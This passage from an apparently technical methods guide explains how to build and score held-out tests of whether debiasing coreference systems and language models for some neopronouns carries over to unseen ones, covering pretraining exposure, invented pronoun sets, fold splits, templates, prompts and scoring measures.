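How much it helps to have seen a pronoun in another use seems to depend on how close that use is to the new one. Before debiasing, the Dutch system linked 88.4% of *hij* pronouns to at least one correct earlier mention, 75.9% of *hen* pronouns and 57.5% of *die* pronouns. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that *hen* did better than *die* because it has always been a personal or possessive pronoun, though a plural one. *Die* is 25 times as common as *hen* in the corpus and still did worse, so seeing a word often is not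 enough. Two words are too few to be sure, though, and a close older use can also cause confusion. In some sentences *hen* could refer to one person or to several, an ambiguity that a newly coined pronoun doesn't have.

*Zeer* is a harder case because it is both the object and possessive form of the neopronoun *zem* and an ordinary word meaning "very" or "sore", which appears 295 times as an adverb in SoNaR-1. Of the six Dutch neopronouns in the study, *zem* had the lowest score before debiasing, 35.7%, while *zhij* had 84.6%. Van Boven and colleagues point out that *zem*, unlike the blend *zhij*, bears little resemblance to the known pronouns, which plausibly explains its low score. Confusion with the adverb could also lower the score, since it includes every *zeer*, and a system that takes *zeer* for an adverb will leave it unlinked. Separate scores for *zem* and *zeer* would show which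 explanation matters more.

The second meaning may also come from another language, as with the Slovak *zem*, because the Dutch system is built on a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa. *Dem*, the object form of *dee*, is also an ordinary Swedish word for "them" and a German form of "the". The Swedish meaning might well help the model, and the German one might hinder it.

A model can see an English form often in training without learning that it is a pronoun. *Tokenization Matters* tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of models pretrained on an open corpus called the Pile. The test gave each model a correct sentence and ungrammatical versions with a word such as "the" or "these" before the pronoun. Depending on size, the models preferred an ungrammatical version in 85% to 95% of cases for *xe* forms and 4% to 24% for *he* forms. Yet Hossain and colleagues counted 133,400 hits for the *xe* forms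 in the Pile. Either few of these hits were pronouns or there were too few hits for the models to learn from.

A test should therefore report results separately for new words and new uses of old words. Both kinds will keep appearing, since people make pronouns from nouns such as *star* as well as from scratch. With a single average, a system could score well by handling blends like *zhij* even if it fails whenever the word has another meaning.

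### How much exposure can distort a test

The clearest measurement comes from a different task, turning English sentences into logical formulas. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) uses *COGS*, whose training set contains certain words in only one grammatical position. The word "hedgehog" appears once in training, as part of a subject ("The hedgehog saw the cat"), and the test then uses it as an object ("The cat saw the hedgehog"). The test is meant to show whether a system can work out the new use from the grammar, but a pretrained model has almost certainly seen "hedgehog" as an object before, so it may get the sentence right without doing so.

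Kim and colleagues removed this advantage in two ways. In one version they replaced each such word with a made-up string of letters, such as *bahufowu*, after searching C4 to make sure that the strings did not occur there. In the other they gave each word a new token with a new embedding, which no pretraining text could have contained. They then trained T5-base, a model pretrained on C4, on each version:

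| Words in the controlled positions | Accuracy on the generalisation test |
|---|---|
| Real English words | 83% |
| Made-up strings of letters | 64% to 69% |
| New tokens, random starting embeddings | 32% |
| New tokens, averaged or previously unused embeddings | 6% |

Even going by the best results, the original test appears to have overstated the model's ability by 14 to 19 percentage points with made-up strings and by about 51 points with new tokens.

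Another test helps explain the drop. It kept the unfamiliar words in the same position as in training, so the model didn't also have to handle a new position. With made-up strings, accuracy on this test fell from 97% to between 70% and 78%, and it was no lower when the word was in a new position. So the strings were hard mainly because they were unfamiliar. With random new tokens, accuracy was 79% in the old position and 37% in the new one, so in that case the model did fail to generalise to the new position.

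Results on other tasks support the explanation that pretraining gave the model an advantage. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) made similar replacements in GeoQuery, a set of questions to turn into database queries, and SCAN, a set of simple commands to turn into actions. The pretrained models scored much lower after the replacements, while models without pretraining did not. The replacements also changed which models scored best. The rank correlation between the original and altered tests was between 0.23 and 0.69, below the 0.7 that Sun and colleagues required for high agreement. A developer who picks a system by its score on familiar words could therefore pick the wrong one for unfamiliar words.

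A good score on a held-out *xe* may therefore overstate how well the system would handle a pronoun that nobody has used yet. The figure of 14 to 19 points doesn't apply directly to pronouns, because it comes from a single older model and mostly concerns nouns. Those nouns are far more common in pretraining than *xe*, so exposure may inflate scores on *xe* less. On the other hand, each word in the experiment appeared once in the training set, while a held-out pronoun never appears in the debiasing data.

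Kim and colleagues argue that keeping the test words out of only the later training shows whether a model can adapt to a task when some words are distributed differently, rather than whether it can handle words it has never seen. This is their reply to the objection that exposure in pretraining doesn't matter because pretraining teaches a different task. They compare such a test with the wug test, a classic experiment in which children hear of one *wug* and have to name two. A child who says "wugs" must have applied a rule, whereas a child who says "slugs" could simply be remembering the word. Both kinds of test are useful for pronouns. A developer who wants to serve today's users of *xe* should test *xe*, whatever the model has seen, but a claim about future pronouns has to be tested with a pronoun that is as new to the model as *wug* is to a child.

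Made-up strings suit that claim better than new tokens do, because an existing tokeniser will build a newly coined pronoun from tokens it already has, as it did with *bahufowu*. New tokens matter only if a developer adds the pronoun to the vocabulary, as in the repair from *Tokenization Matters*.

### When the training data are secret

Most companies do not publish their pretraining data, so researchers often use open corpora as a stand-in. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used C4 for Llama 3.1. The first Llama was trained on C4, and they assumed the newer model was too, although its developers had not disclosed the composition of its data. A pronoun found in C4 has probably reached other collections of web text, so the model is likely to have seen it. But a pronoun's absence from C4 can't establish that the model hasn't seen it, because the undisclosed data may include pages that C4 lacks.

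Many developers publish the tokeniser, which gives a weak clue about whether a model has seen a pronoun. A form with its own token was common in the text used to build the tokeniser, though perhaps with another meaning. A form split into several tokens was less common in that text but may still have appeared. The tokeniser in *Tokenization Matters* used an average of 1.87 tokens per neopronoun form, compared with 1.20 for the *he* and *she* forms. It split *thon* in two, but the three tokenisers that Bunzeck and Zarrieß examined kept it whole, so the check has to use the tokeniser of the model being tested.

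The simplest approach is to use a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo, which was trained on Dolma, and search that data for the pronoun. Where that isn't possible, researchers can invent a pronoun set for the test, so that no earlier text can contain it as a pronoun. They should still search open corpora and dictionaries for its forms, since a short string may well be a word in some language. They can also use a real pronoun coined after the model's training data ended, but they need evidence of the date, because new pronouns often circulate before anyone reports on them.

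Once a paper prints an invented pronoun in hundreds of example sentences, later models may learn it from the paper, so it can no longer be assumed to be unseen. One remedy is to generate new pronouns for every test and publish the program that makes them instead of a fixed list. Scores will then vary with the pronouns generated, so each test needs several. Systems tested at different times should also be compared on a shared set.

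Researchers can also keep the test set private, so that the same forms stay usable for longer and scores can be compared over time. However, outsiders then can't check the sentences for mistakes. The set also isn't fully private if the model runs on a company's servers, because every test sends the sentences to the company. A contract or setting that excludes the sentences from training reduces this risk, and replacing the forms now and then limits the damage if they leak.

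### An exposure statement

A study can put all this in a short table beside its results. It should list every form of the set, because a single familiar form can change the score, and write "not checked" where nobody has looked. Here is one for *dee*, as van Boven and colleagues used it to test a system debiased with *hen* and *die*:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forms tested | *dee*, *dem*, *dijr* |
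| System | wl-coref, a coreference system, built on XLM-RoBERTa-base |
| Tokeniser | *dee*: two tokens; *dem* and *dijr*: not reported |
| Pretraining | Not checked; some exposure is possible, since *dee* was an option in a 2016 Dutch vote on gender-neutral pronouns |
| Task training | None of the three forms occurs in SoNaR-1 |
| Debiasing data | None of the three forms; only *hen* and *die* sets added |
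| Prompt | None; the system takes no instructions or examples |
| Other meanings | *dem*: "them" in Swedish, a form of "the" in German |
| Claim the test can support | Whether debiasing with *hen* and *die* helps with a pronoun absent from task training and debiasing data |
| Claim it cannot support | Whether it helps with a pronoun that the language model has never met |

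## Building the held-out test

To build a held-out test, a researcher has to choose the pronouns, divide them between debiasing and testing, put them into texts, and decide what to tell the model about them. Any of these choices can change the score even when the system stays the same, so the reasons for each belong in the write-up.

### Step 1: choose the pronoun sets

A test can only use a handful of pronoun sets, so one unusual set can shift the average a lot. Before debiasing, the system that van Boven and colleagues tested resolved an average of 49.7% of pronouns correctly across six Dutch neopronouns. Without the blend *zhij*, the average would have been about 43%. The sample should therefore vary in the properties most likely to affect the score: resemblance to known pronouns, number of tokens, regularity and real use.

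Counting how many letters have to change to turn a new form into a known one may not be enough to measure resemblance. *Zhij*, *dij*, *nij* and *vij* are each one letter away from *hij*, but the system did far better on *zhij* than on the other three and *dee*, which together averaged about 44%. This may be because *zhij* contains the whole word *hij*. A researcher could record both the letter count and whether the form contains a known pronoun.

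The sample should include forms that the tokeniser keeps whole and forms that it splits. Using only whole forms is convenient but leaves out most neopronouns. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models reuse a person's pronoun, covers only *he*, *she* and *they* because each is a single token.

In a regular set, the other forms follow from the first, as in *thon/thon/thons/thons/thonself*, whereas *xyr* can't be worked out from *xe*. Regularity can't be the main factor in how easy a set is for models, though it might help. When Hossain and colleagues asked models to fill in declared pronouns, accuracy was 18.1% for *thon* and 2.1% for *co*, which follows the same pattern (*co/co/cos/cos/coself*).

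To reflect real use, the sample needs some established neopronouns, because people use them now, and some noun-based sets such as *star/star/stars/stars/starself*. Hossain and colleagues left out sets based on nouns, emoji, numbers and names because they are rare. That is reasonable for a test of today's most common neopronouns, but these sets are the main reason to expect new pronouns to keep appearing. Name-based sets need separate treatment because, in a sentence like "John lost Johns keys", a system can find the right person by matching the spelling, without recognising a pronoun.

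### Step 2: invent new sets

An invented set is the best stand-in for a pronoun that nobody has coined yet. Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *WINODICT*, made up words to test whether language models can learn a word from its definition. Their method has four steps:

1. Count how often sequences of one, two and three letters occur in English words.
2. Draw sequences according to these counts and join them into new words.
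3. Discard any word with a three-letter sequence that no other English word contains.
4. Sort the remaining words into five groups, from most to least probable according to the letter counts, and keep about 500 in each.

A researcher can compare the groups to check whether a system does better on words that look English. Eisenschlos and colleagues found no clear effect from a word's resemblance to English or from its number of tokens. But they gave their models a definition of each word, which a coreference system doesn't get for a new pronoun.

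Another option is UniPseudo, a program that invents words modelled on a list of real ones. In *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)*, Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues (2024) gave it frequent six-letter nouns and verbs, then removed by hand any result too close to a real English word or too unlike one. This left 49 words, such as *theord*. For pronouns, the list should contain short function words instead, since strings modelled on nouns tend to look like nouns.

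Every candidate still has to be checked against corpora and dictionaries, since a string such as *drin* looks unused to an English reader but is everyday German for "inside". *Smeb* passes the three-letter rule because *sme* occurs in *smell* and *meb* in *somebody*. Its forms, following the pattern of *thon*, are *smeb/smeb/smebs/smebs/smebself*. A second invented set could have irregular forms like those of *xe*.

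Even an invented word can have associations for a model. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave the things in their reasoning problems invented names such as *Kitylu* and *Atool*, so that models could not answer from remembered facts. Although they argue that such names carry no earlier meaning, *Atool* contains *tool*, and a tokeniser could well split it there. Using several sets of invented pronouns makes it less likely that one accidental association decides the result.

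Invented pronoun sets can't replace noun-based ones, because it is unclear how much a word's older use interferes with a model's handling of the new one. Eisenschlos and colleagues tested both invented words and existing words with new definitions. On the two halves of their test, PaLM 540B, a large Google model from 2022, scored 75.6% and 60.4% with the existing words, compared with 78.6% and 68.5% with the invented ones. Mortensen and colleagues found no such difference between invented words and existing words used in an unusual word class, as in "If I asked you to day it". *Star* as a pronoun has both a new meaning and a new word class, so neither result shows how well a model will handle it.

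*WINODICT* replaces the word that holds the clue to what a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they plested violence", and a reader can't tell who *they* are without knowing that *to plest* means to fear. Without definitions, PaLM scored about 52%, close to guessing. A pronoun test instead replaces the pronoun and leaves the clue in ordinary English. In "The counselor informed the patient that smebs qualifications were in psychology", a reader can work out whose qualifications they are without having seen *smebs* before.

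### Step 3: involve people who use neopronouns

Van Boven and colleagues took their six neopronouns from a public list on a Dutch pronoun website. They acknowledge that mostly cisgender people carried out the study, that they did not actively involve nonbinary and transgender people, and that they may have missed risks and barriers as a result. They call such involvement essential in future work. Six people reviewed their list of neutral nouns, but the researchers found them through their own contacts, and none used a neopronoun.

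One reason to involve people who use neopronouns in building the test is fairness, since they are harmed when a system fails. Another is that they know things a word list leaves out, such as which forms people combine and which sets exist mainly as jokes. Some of the uses of *bunself* and *zirself* that Lauscher and colleagues found on Reddit came from people making fun of neopronouns.

They would also catch mistakes in the test sentences. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* includes a prompt about a janitor that reads "aer gained some fame for aer debut novel". The pronoun tables in Lauscher et al. and Hossain et al. both give *ae* as the subject form and *aer* as the object and possessive form, so the first *aer* should be *ae*. A model that handles this sentence badly may be reacting to the grammatical error.

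However, the pronouns that matter most to people today may not be the best ones for testing whether debiasing carries over. In the 2016 Dutch vote on gender-neutral pronouns, about 500 members of the transgender community preferred *hen* to *die* and *dee*. That is a good reason for a developer to support *hen* first, but it also makes *hen* likely to appear in the debiasing data, which would rule it out as a held-out pronoun. It would be sensible to pay people who use neopronouns to choose the established and noun-based sets and to check every kind of item, and to have a program draw the invented sets at random. Whoever chooses should finish before anyone has seen a score, because otherwise it is too easy to drop a pronoun that spoils the result.

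### Step 4: split the pronouns and the documents

With a single split, the result depends on which pronouns are in the test. Rotating the held-out pronouns avoids this. The researcher divides the pronoun sets into groups and runs the experiment once for each group, holding out that group and debiasing with the rest. Each run is called a fold.

Sets that share a form have to stay in the same group. The Dutch sets *dee/dem/dijr* and *dij/dem/dijr* share two of their three forms. A system debiased with *dee* would already have been trained on *dem* and *dijr*, so only the subject form would be new in a test on *dij*. In English, Hossain and colleagues' versions of *e* and *ey* share *em* and *emself*. Lauscher and colleagues list another version of *e*, *e/em/eir/eirs/emself*, which differs from *ey* only in the subject form. The comparison between sets therefore has to cover every form, not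 just the sets' names.

The documents also need to be split between the debiasing and test data. If a story appears in the debiasing data with *xe* and in the test with *thon*, the system could link *thon* correctly because it memorized who did what in the first version, without learning anything about new pronouns. The same applies to sentence templates. Van Boven and colleagues divided the 861 documents of their corpus into 70% for training, 15% for development and 15% for testing, with a similar mix of genres in each part. When Hossain and colleagues put solved examples into a prompt, they chose ones whose template, name and pronoun all differed from those of the test item.

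Here is an example with six English sets:

| Set | Forms | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| *xe* | xe, xem, xyr, xyrs, xemself | Established, irregular |
| *thon* | thon, thon, thons, thons, thonself | Established, regular |
| *e* | e, em, es, ems, emself | Established, shares forms with *ey* |
| *ey* | ey, em, eir, eirs, emself | Established, shares forms with *e* |
| *star* | star, star, stars, stars, starself | Noun-based, regular |
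| *smeb* | smeb, smeb, smebs, smebs, smebself | Invented, regular |

*E* and *ey* must go together, and the other four can form two pairs:

| Fold | Sets in the debiasing data | Held-out sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *xe*, *thon*, *star*, *smeb* | *e*, *ey* |
| 2 | *thon*, *e*, *ey*, *smeb* | *xe*, *star* |
| 3 | *xe*, *e*, *ey*, *star* | *thon*, *smeb* |

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 documents annotated for coreference and uses 700 for debiasing, 150 for development and 150 for testing. In each fold, the researcher puts each of the four debiasing pronoun sets into 175 of the 700 documents. The researcher then makes two copies of the 150 test documents, one for each held-out pronoun set, plus the control versions needed for scoring. After three folds, each of the six pronoun sets has a score from a system that was not debiased with it.

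Each fold has to start from the original system, because a system debiased with *xe* in fold 1 would carry that training into fold 2. The development documents also have to exclude the held-out pronouns. Developers use these documents to make choices such as when to stop training, and if they stop when the score on *xe* is highest, *xe* has influenced the training. Van Boven and colleagues averaged their main results over five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Using five seeds for each fold here would take 15 debiasing runs.

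A harder test holds out a whole kind of pronoun. Fold 2 already does this for noun-based sets, because *star* is the only one. If the researcher added *vam/vamp/vamps/vamps/vampself*, another noun-based set on Lauscher and colleagues' list, holding out both together would still show whether debiasing with other kinds of pronoun helps with noun-based ones. Holding them out separately would show whether debiasing with one noun-based set helps with the other.

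### Step 5: choose the texts

The researcher can rewrite texts from an existing corpus, fill in templates, or collect texts that people originally wrote with neopronouns.

| Source | Can test any pronoun | Same sentences for every pronoun | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten corpus | Yes | Yes | Rewriting removes information and adds some errors |
| Templates | Yes | Yes | Short, artificial sentences |
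| Natural text | Only pronouns that people already write with | No | Scarce, and hard to compare across pronouns |

Rewriting is the usual choice for coreference systems because annotated corpora already exist. In *How Conservative are Language Models?*, Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022) replaced gendered pronouns with gender-neutral ones, and the models' losses, a measure of prediction error, rose significantly. Swapping only the pronouns can produce clashes such as *Vader en haar kind* ("Father and her child"). Van Boven and colleagues' procedure prevents these by using name placeholders and neutral nouns.

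These two extra changes make the text harder for the system even before any pronoun is changed, lowering its general coreference score from 55.57 to 51.41. A fair test therefore compares *xe* with *he* in texts that have both gone through these changes.

Some of the difficulty comes from lost information. The Dutch words for "aunt", "brother" and "niece" all become *familielid* ("family member"), so a story about an aunt and her brother becomes one about two family members. The pronoun swap also removes information. Van Boven and colleagues gave everyone in a document the same pronoun, but a real article about someone who uses *xe* will usually refer to other people as *he* or *she*. A researcher could make the test more realistic by using the coreference annotations to change only one person's pronouns. But if everyone else is *he* or *she*, the system may find the right person by elimination,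 so using one pronoun for everybody is the safer main test.

Rewriting also can't turn a text into one about a nonbinary person. Van Boven and colleagues warn that their gains may not extend to texts by nonbinary people, who may also use other new words, such as *brus* for "sibling", a blend of *broer* ("brother") and *zus* ("sister").

Natural text avoids these problems. The best-known source is GICoref, a collection of documents by or about trans people compiled by Cao and Daumé. It includes people whose pronouns change within a document, which rewriting programs do not normally produce. Cao and Daumé had trouble finding material because many publications had only recently begun to allow gender-inclusive language, or still did not. They used rewriting for another part of their work, though they consider it "essentially impossible to do flawlessly".

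GICoref can't be the main held-out test because its *xe* sentences and its *he* sentences come from different texts, so a system may do worse on *xe* only because those texts are harder. A researcher can't just swap the pronouns either, because, as Gautam and colleagues point out, nobody has checked that natural sentences stay grammatical and coherent with another pronoun. Natural texts also don't contain a pronoun invented for the test. GICoref is more useful as a final check. If debiasing with other pronouns improves results on *xe* in rewritten texts but not in GICoref, the rewritten texts are probably too artificial.

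Researchers can also commission texts. For *ProText*, 100 native English speakers wrote 640 texts, averaging 66 words, about people whose pronouns and descriptions the researchers had assigned. The researchers left out some combinations, such as *mom* with *he*, because the writers found them confusing and often wrote inconsistent texts. Writers unfamiliar with neopronouns would probably have the same trouble with *xyr*, so this approach needs writers who use such pronouns.

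Templates give the most control, but only if the researcher balances them. WinoPron, the test by Gautam and colleagues, began as a correction of an older one called Winogender. The two tests divide their templates among the grammatical forms as follows:

| Form | Winogender | WinoPron |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (*he*, *xe*) | 89 | 120 |
| Object (*him*, *xem*) | 4 | 120 |
| Possessive (*his*, *xyr*) | 27 | 120 |

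The imbalance matters because every system Gautam and colleagues tested had trouble with object forms. FLAN-T5-xl, one of the best, resolved 94.3% of subject forms, 89.3% of possessives and 81.9% of object forms. These figures average 92.8% in Winogender's proportions and 88.5% in equal proportions, so the system would gain more than four points just because the test has few object forms. In a held-out test, if the *thon* sentences were mostly subjects and the *xe* sentences mostly objects, *thon* would seem easier even if the system treated the two pronouns alike. Each pronoun should therefore appear in the same sentences, with a separate score for each form.

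Gautam and colleagues also found that 17% of the Winogender sentences needed edits to work with singular *they*, because the verb changes, as in "he was" and "they were". Their new templates use past-tense verbs other than *was* and *were*, so every pronoun fits the same sentence.

In German, possessives change their ending to match the possessed noun, so for *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) used only feminine possessed nouns, because these give every pronoun the same *-e* ending. They translated 111 of their 240 main templates from English and wrote the other 129 from scratch, since translations can be unnatural or miss the grammar being tested.

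### Step 6: give the pronoun two possible referents and have people check

Hossain and colleagues' test includes the item "Aamari was very stoic. Xe rarely showed any emotion." It works well there because the model has to supply the missing *xe*. It would be a poor coreference item because Aamari is the only person in the text, so a system that links every unfamiliar word to the nearest person would get it right. Gautam and colleagues did write one-person versions of their templates, but as a baseline to find out whether a model can do the task at all.

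A second person helps only if nothing else in the item rules that person out as the pronoun's referent. In *GRUFF*, the other person always has a different pronoun, which makes the correct answer clear. This suits its task of filling a gap with the right pronoun, but it would give away the answer in a coreference test, because if the owner is *he* throughout, *xe* must be the vet. The two people should therefore have no pronouns elsewhere in the item, or the same ones.

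WinoPron's templates also come in pairs that are identical until the pronoun and have opposite answers, as with the counselor's qualifications and the patient's insurance. A system that always chooses the first person mentioned gets one of each pair right and scores 50%. A model may still use other shortcuts, such as linking *counselor* to *psychology* because the words often occur together, and Gautam and colleagues warn that this inflates the scores. The same shortcut is available for every pronoun in a given sentence, so it distorts the comparison between pronouns less than it distorts each score.

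Names can bring back the gender cues that the rest of the design removes. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the models correctly filled in *he* forms 92.1% of the time for typically male names and 34.7% for typically female ones. For neopronouns, the ten names with the highest accuracy were all unisex, and the ten with the lowest were all female. A test should use placeholders, job titles or the same balanced list of names for every pronoun.

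People then need to check the items. A program can check them first, as it did for WinoPron, to confirm that no form is missing, that paired sentences are identical up to the pronoun, and that there are no extra pronouns. For a rewritten corpus, it should also check that the document does not already use the new form in another sense. For example, a text about astronomy is unsuitable for testing *star* as a pronoun.

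A person has to read each template to tell whether it is clear who the pronoun refers to. Gautam and colleagues had to rewrite sentences about a doctor, a patient and someone's diagnosis, because "his diagnosis" could be the one the doctor made or the one the patient received. A checker who had not written the final WinoPron templates judged that 98.2% had one correct answer. *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution* (Baumler and Rudinger, 2022) reports that a fluent speaker correctly resolved 96 of 100 sampled templates. That test requires choosing between a named person and a group, so it depends on *they* having a singular and a plural use, and Baumler and Rudinger point out that it can't test neopronouns.

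It helps to have people solve the items with the new pronouns as well as with *he*. Three annotators, one of them an author, filled the gaps in 600 *GRUFF* items without a mistake, including those with the German neopronouns *xier* and *en*. If readers who have never seen *smeb* can also find the right person, an unclear sentence can't explain a system's failure.

### Step 7: decide what to tell the model

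Dedicated coreference systems read only the text, but a language model also reads instructions, which may explain the pronoun. Each amount of explanation tests a different ability:

| Information about the pronoun | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The item alone | Recognise an unfamiliar form as a pronoun |
| Some forms in use | "Sophia is a writer and vi gained some fame for vis debut novel" | Work out from the sentence that *vi* and *vis* refer to Sophia |
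| Part of the set declared | "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem" | Use the declared forms and guess the others |
| Whole set declared | "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" | Choose the right form from a list |

The *vi* example is from *GIFI*, which does not declare the pronoun's forms, whereas *Do They Understand Them?* declares all five. A low score would therefore mean something different in each test, even for the same model and pronoun.

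When a prompt declares only part of a pronoun set, the model may have to write forms it can't derive. It could reasonably predict *thons* from "thon/thon", but it can't derive *xyr* from "xe/xem". The test should score declared and undeclared forms separately. Otherwise, an irregular set will look harder just because the prompt left out more of the information the model needed.

A writing task can also be impossible if the prompt gives no information about which pronoun to use. When the German sentences in *GRUFF* gave no pronoun for the person, models almost always chose the expected *er* ("he") or *sie* ("she") after masculine and feminine nouns, but almost never chose a neopronoun after gender-neutral ones. Once an earlier sentence had used *xier* or *en*, they could repeat it. The near-zero score without that sentence shows which pronouns the models default to, but very little about whether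 they can use *xier* after someone else has.

Debiasing is supposed to close the accuracy gap between *he* or *she* and neopronouns, but the wording of a pronoun declaration can also change that gap. Hossain and colleagues compared a full sentence ("Aamari's pronouns are ...") with pronouns in brackets after the name. With the sentence, accuracy was 69.5% for *he* and *she* and 9.5% for neopronouns, a gap of 60 points. With the brackets, it was 82.2% and 5.9%, a gap of 76 points. If a researcher used brackets before debiasing and the full sentence afterward, the gap could appear to shrink by 16 points even if debiasing had no effect.

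To measure whether debiasing carries over, the main version of the test should give the model no information about the new pronoun, because a search engine has none when it processes a page about a stranger. A second version can use the same items but declare the pronoun's full set of forms. If a model succeeds only with the declaration, it can do the coreference task but does not recognise the new form as a pronoun on its own.

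## Scoring the test and reading the result

A coreference system sorts the mentions in a text into clusters, one for each person or thing. A researcher has to turn those clusters into a score for how well the system handles a pronoun, then work out whether debiasing caused any change in that score.

### The pronoun score

General coreference scores cover every entity in a text, so trouble with a few pronouns barely affects them. Van Boven and colleagues therefore introduced the pronoun score, which covers only third-person singular pronouns:

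pronoun score = (pronouns that the system links to at least one correct earlier mention ÷ all pronouns tested) × 100%

They explain it with a short story. Raven walks into the kitchen and asks a roommate, Thorn: "'Did you sleep well?', they asked their roommate." Thorn answers "No Raven" and complains that Tobi called too early. The text mentions Raven four times (*Raven*, *they*, *their*, *Raven*) and Thorn four times (*you*, *their roommate*, *Thorn*, *me*). If a system misses only *they*, it has still linked *their* to Raven. That is one of Raven's two pronouns, so its pronoun score is 50%.

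LEA, the general score that they report beside it, comes out much higher. It works out what share of each entity's links the system found and gives more weight to entities with more mentions:

1. Raven's four mentions form six pairs. Without *they*, the system has three mentions and three pairs, which is half of the links.
2. The system found all of Thorn's links.
3. Recall is (4 × ½ + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 6/8. Tobi has only one mention and doesn't count.
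4. Precision is 1, because every link the system made is correct.
5. F1 combines the two: 2 × 1 × 6/8 ÷ (1 + 6/8) = 6/7, or about 86%.

The same thing happens with real data. Before debiasing, the Dutch system's pronoun score was 12.5 points lower for *hen* than for *hij*, but its LEA score was only about two points lower.

The pronoun score does not count false links. A system that put every mention in a text into one cluster would score 100%, since each pronoun would share a cluster with the right person. Van Boven and colleagues left false links out to keep the score easy to interpret and because LEA already penalises them. Since debiasing may cause a system to link nouns such as *dinner* to people, evaluations should report LEA's precision and a count of these false links next to the pronoun score.

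The score also gives credit for linking one pronoun to another. If a system linked *they* and *their* to each other but not to Raven, it would still get 50%, even though its output would not show who *they* refers to. A stricter version could require a name or noun among the correct earlier mentions. Requiring every correct earlier mention would be too strict, as van Boven and colleagues point out. In the Raven example, *their* would then fail only because the system had overlooked *they*, so one mistake would count twice and the score would be zero.

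The score doesn't show whether the system overlooked a pronoun or linked it to the wrong person. Cao and Daumé distinguish these errors by separately counting the pronouns the system detects.

### Forced choice in language models

Many pronoun tests have language models fill in a missing word instead of producing clusters. In a forced choice, a program fills the gap in "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion" with *He*, *She*, *They* and *Xe* in turn. The model assigns a probability to each version, and the most probable one counts as its answer.

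A model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token multiplies the result by a number below one, so a pronoun that the tokeniser splits tends to lose to one that it keeps whole. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Here is an invented example with a sentence that has ten other tokens:

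| | *him* (one token) | *xem* (*x* + *em*) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the other tokens | −20 | −20 |
| Log-probability of the pronoun | −3 | −4 − 0.5 = −4.5 |
| Total | −23 | −24.5 |
| Number of tokens | 11 | 12 |
| Average per token | −2.09 | −2.04 |

The version with *him* has the higher total log-probability, but the version with *xem* has the higher average. Mewes and colleagues used averages in their German test for this reason. Other researchers use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of minus the average log-probability. This leads to the same choice, because the version with the lowest perplexity always has the highest average.

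Averaging can also overcorrect. Once a model has read *x*, the *em* that follows may be easy to predict, which improves the average. Some split pronouns could then score better than the correct pronoun. To check for this, a researcher should count how often the model picks *xem* in sentences that call for *him*, and report results using both total and average scores.

The baseline for guessing has a similar problem. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, but Mewes and colleagues decided not to use that figure because models favour traditional pronouns. For example, a model that always answered *he* would score 100% on *he* and 0% on *xe*.

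### Whether probabilities match what models write

Chatbot users see the text a model writes, not its probabilities. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) checked whether scoring a model by its text gives the same result as scoring it by its probabilities. They adapted three English misgendering tests so that both methods could use the same items, and ran them on six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. To turn a gap item into a writing task, they cut the text off before the gap, let the model continue, and counted the first pronoun it wrote as its answer. To turn a writing task into a gap item, they took the model's own continuation and replaced its pronoun with each alternative.

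The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of items with *xe*. Subramonian and colleagues also calculated a correlation that is 0 when the methods are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was between 0.40 and 0.76 on TANGO, a test originally designed for generated text, but close to zero on *MISGENDERED*, the gap-filling test by Hossain and colleagues. The correlation on *MISGENDERED* was low partly because the results were lopsided. When a model gets nearly every item right by one method, little variation is left to correlate.

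Forced-choice results will probably differ somewhat from the pronouns a model writes in its own text. Suppose a model gives *xe* a 60% chance and *he* a 40% chance of filling a gap in a sentence. Forced choice records *xe* every time, but a chatbot that samples words with these probabilities will write *he* about 40% of the time. Forced choice also uses the words after the gap, which a model has not yet produced when it writes the pronoun.

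Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations. They found that the automatic check missed misgendering that came after the first pronoun, and that it could count a pronoun that referred to someone else as an error. It also counted a text with no pronouns as correct. Llama-70B often repeated the name or occupation of people who use *xe* instead of using a pronoun, though it used pronouns for other people. Debiasing that only taught a model to avoid *xe* would therefore look like a success. Scores for generated text should list correct, wrong and missing pronouns separately.

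Some misgendering involves no pronoun. After a prompt declaring that Elizabeth's pronouns are *he/him/his*, some models called Elizabeth a girl. People have to check at least a sample of the outputs for such cases. Subramonian and colleagues chose not to use a coreference system to work out whom each pronoun referred to, since it could itself fail to recognise neopronouns. A language model judge might have the same weakness.

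They recommend choosing the method to fit the intended use, so a chatbot would be tested on the text it generates and software that ranks existing sentences on the probabilities it assigns to them. By the same reasoning, the pronoun score suits a coreference system.

### The share of the gap closed

A gain of ten points means a lot if *thon* was 12 points behind *he*, and much less if it was 40 points behind. The share of the gap closed takes this into account. It is a calculation proposed here, not an established measure:

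share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap after debiasing ÷ gap before debiasing)

The gap is the score on a well-handled pronoun, such as *he*, minus the score on the pronoun being tested. Both scores must come from the same system and from texts identical except for the pronoun. If debiasing leaves *he* at 90% and raises *thon* from 50% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, so debiasing has closed 75% of it. A result of zero means the gap has not changed, and a negative result means it has grown.

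The measure can mislead in three situations:

- **The familiar pronoun gets worse.** If *he* falls from 90% to 80% and *thon* stays at 50%, the formula gives 25%, although the system handles nobody's pronouns better. The original scores should always appear beside the share.
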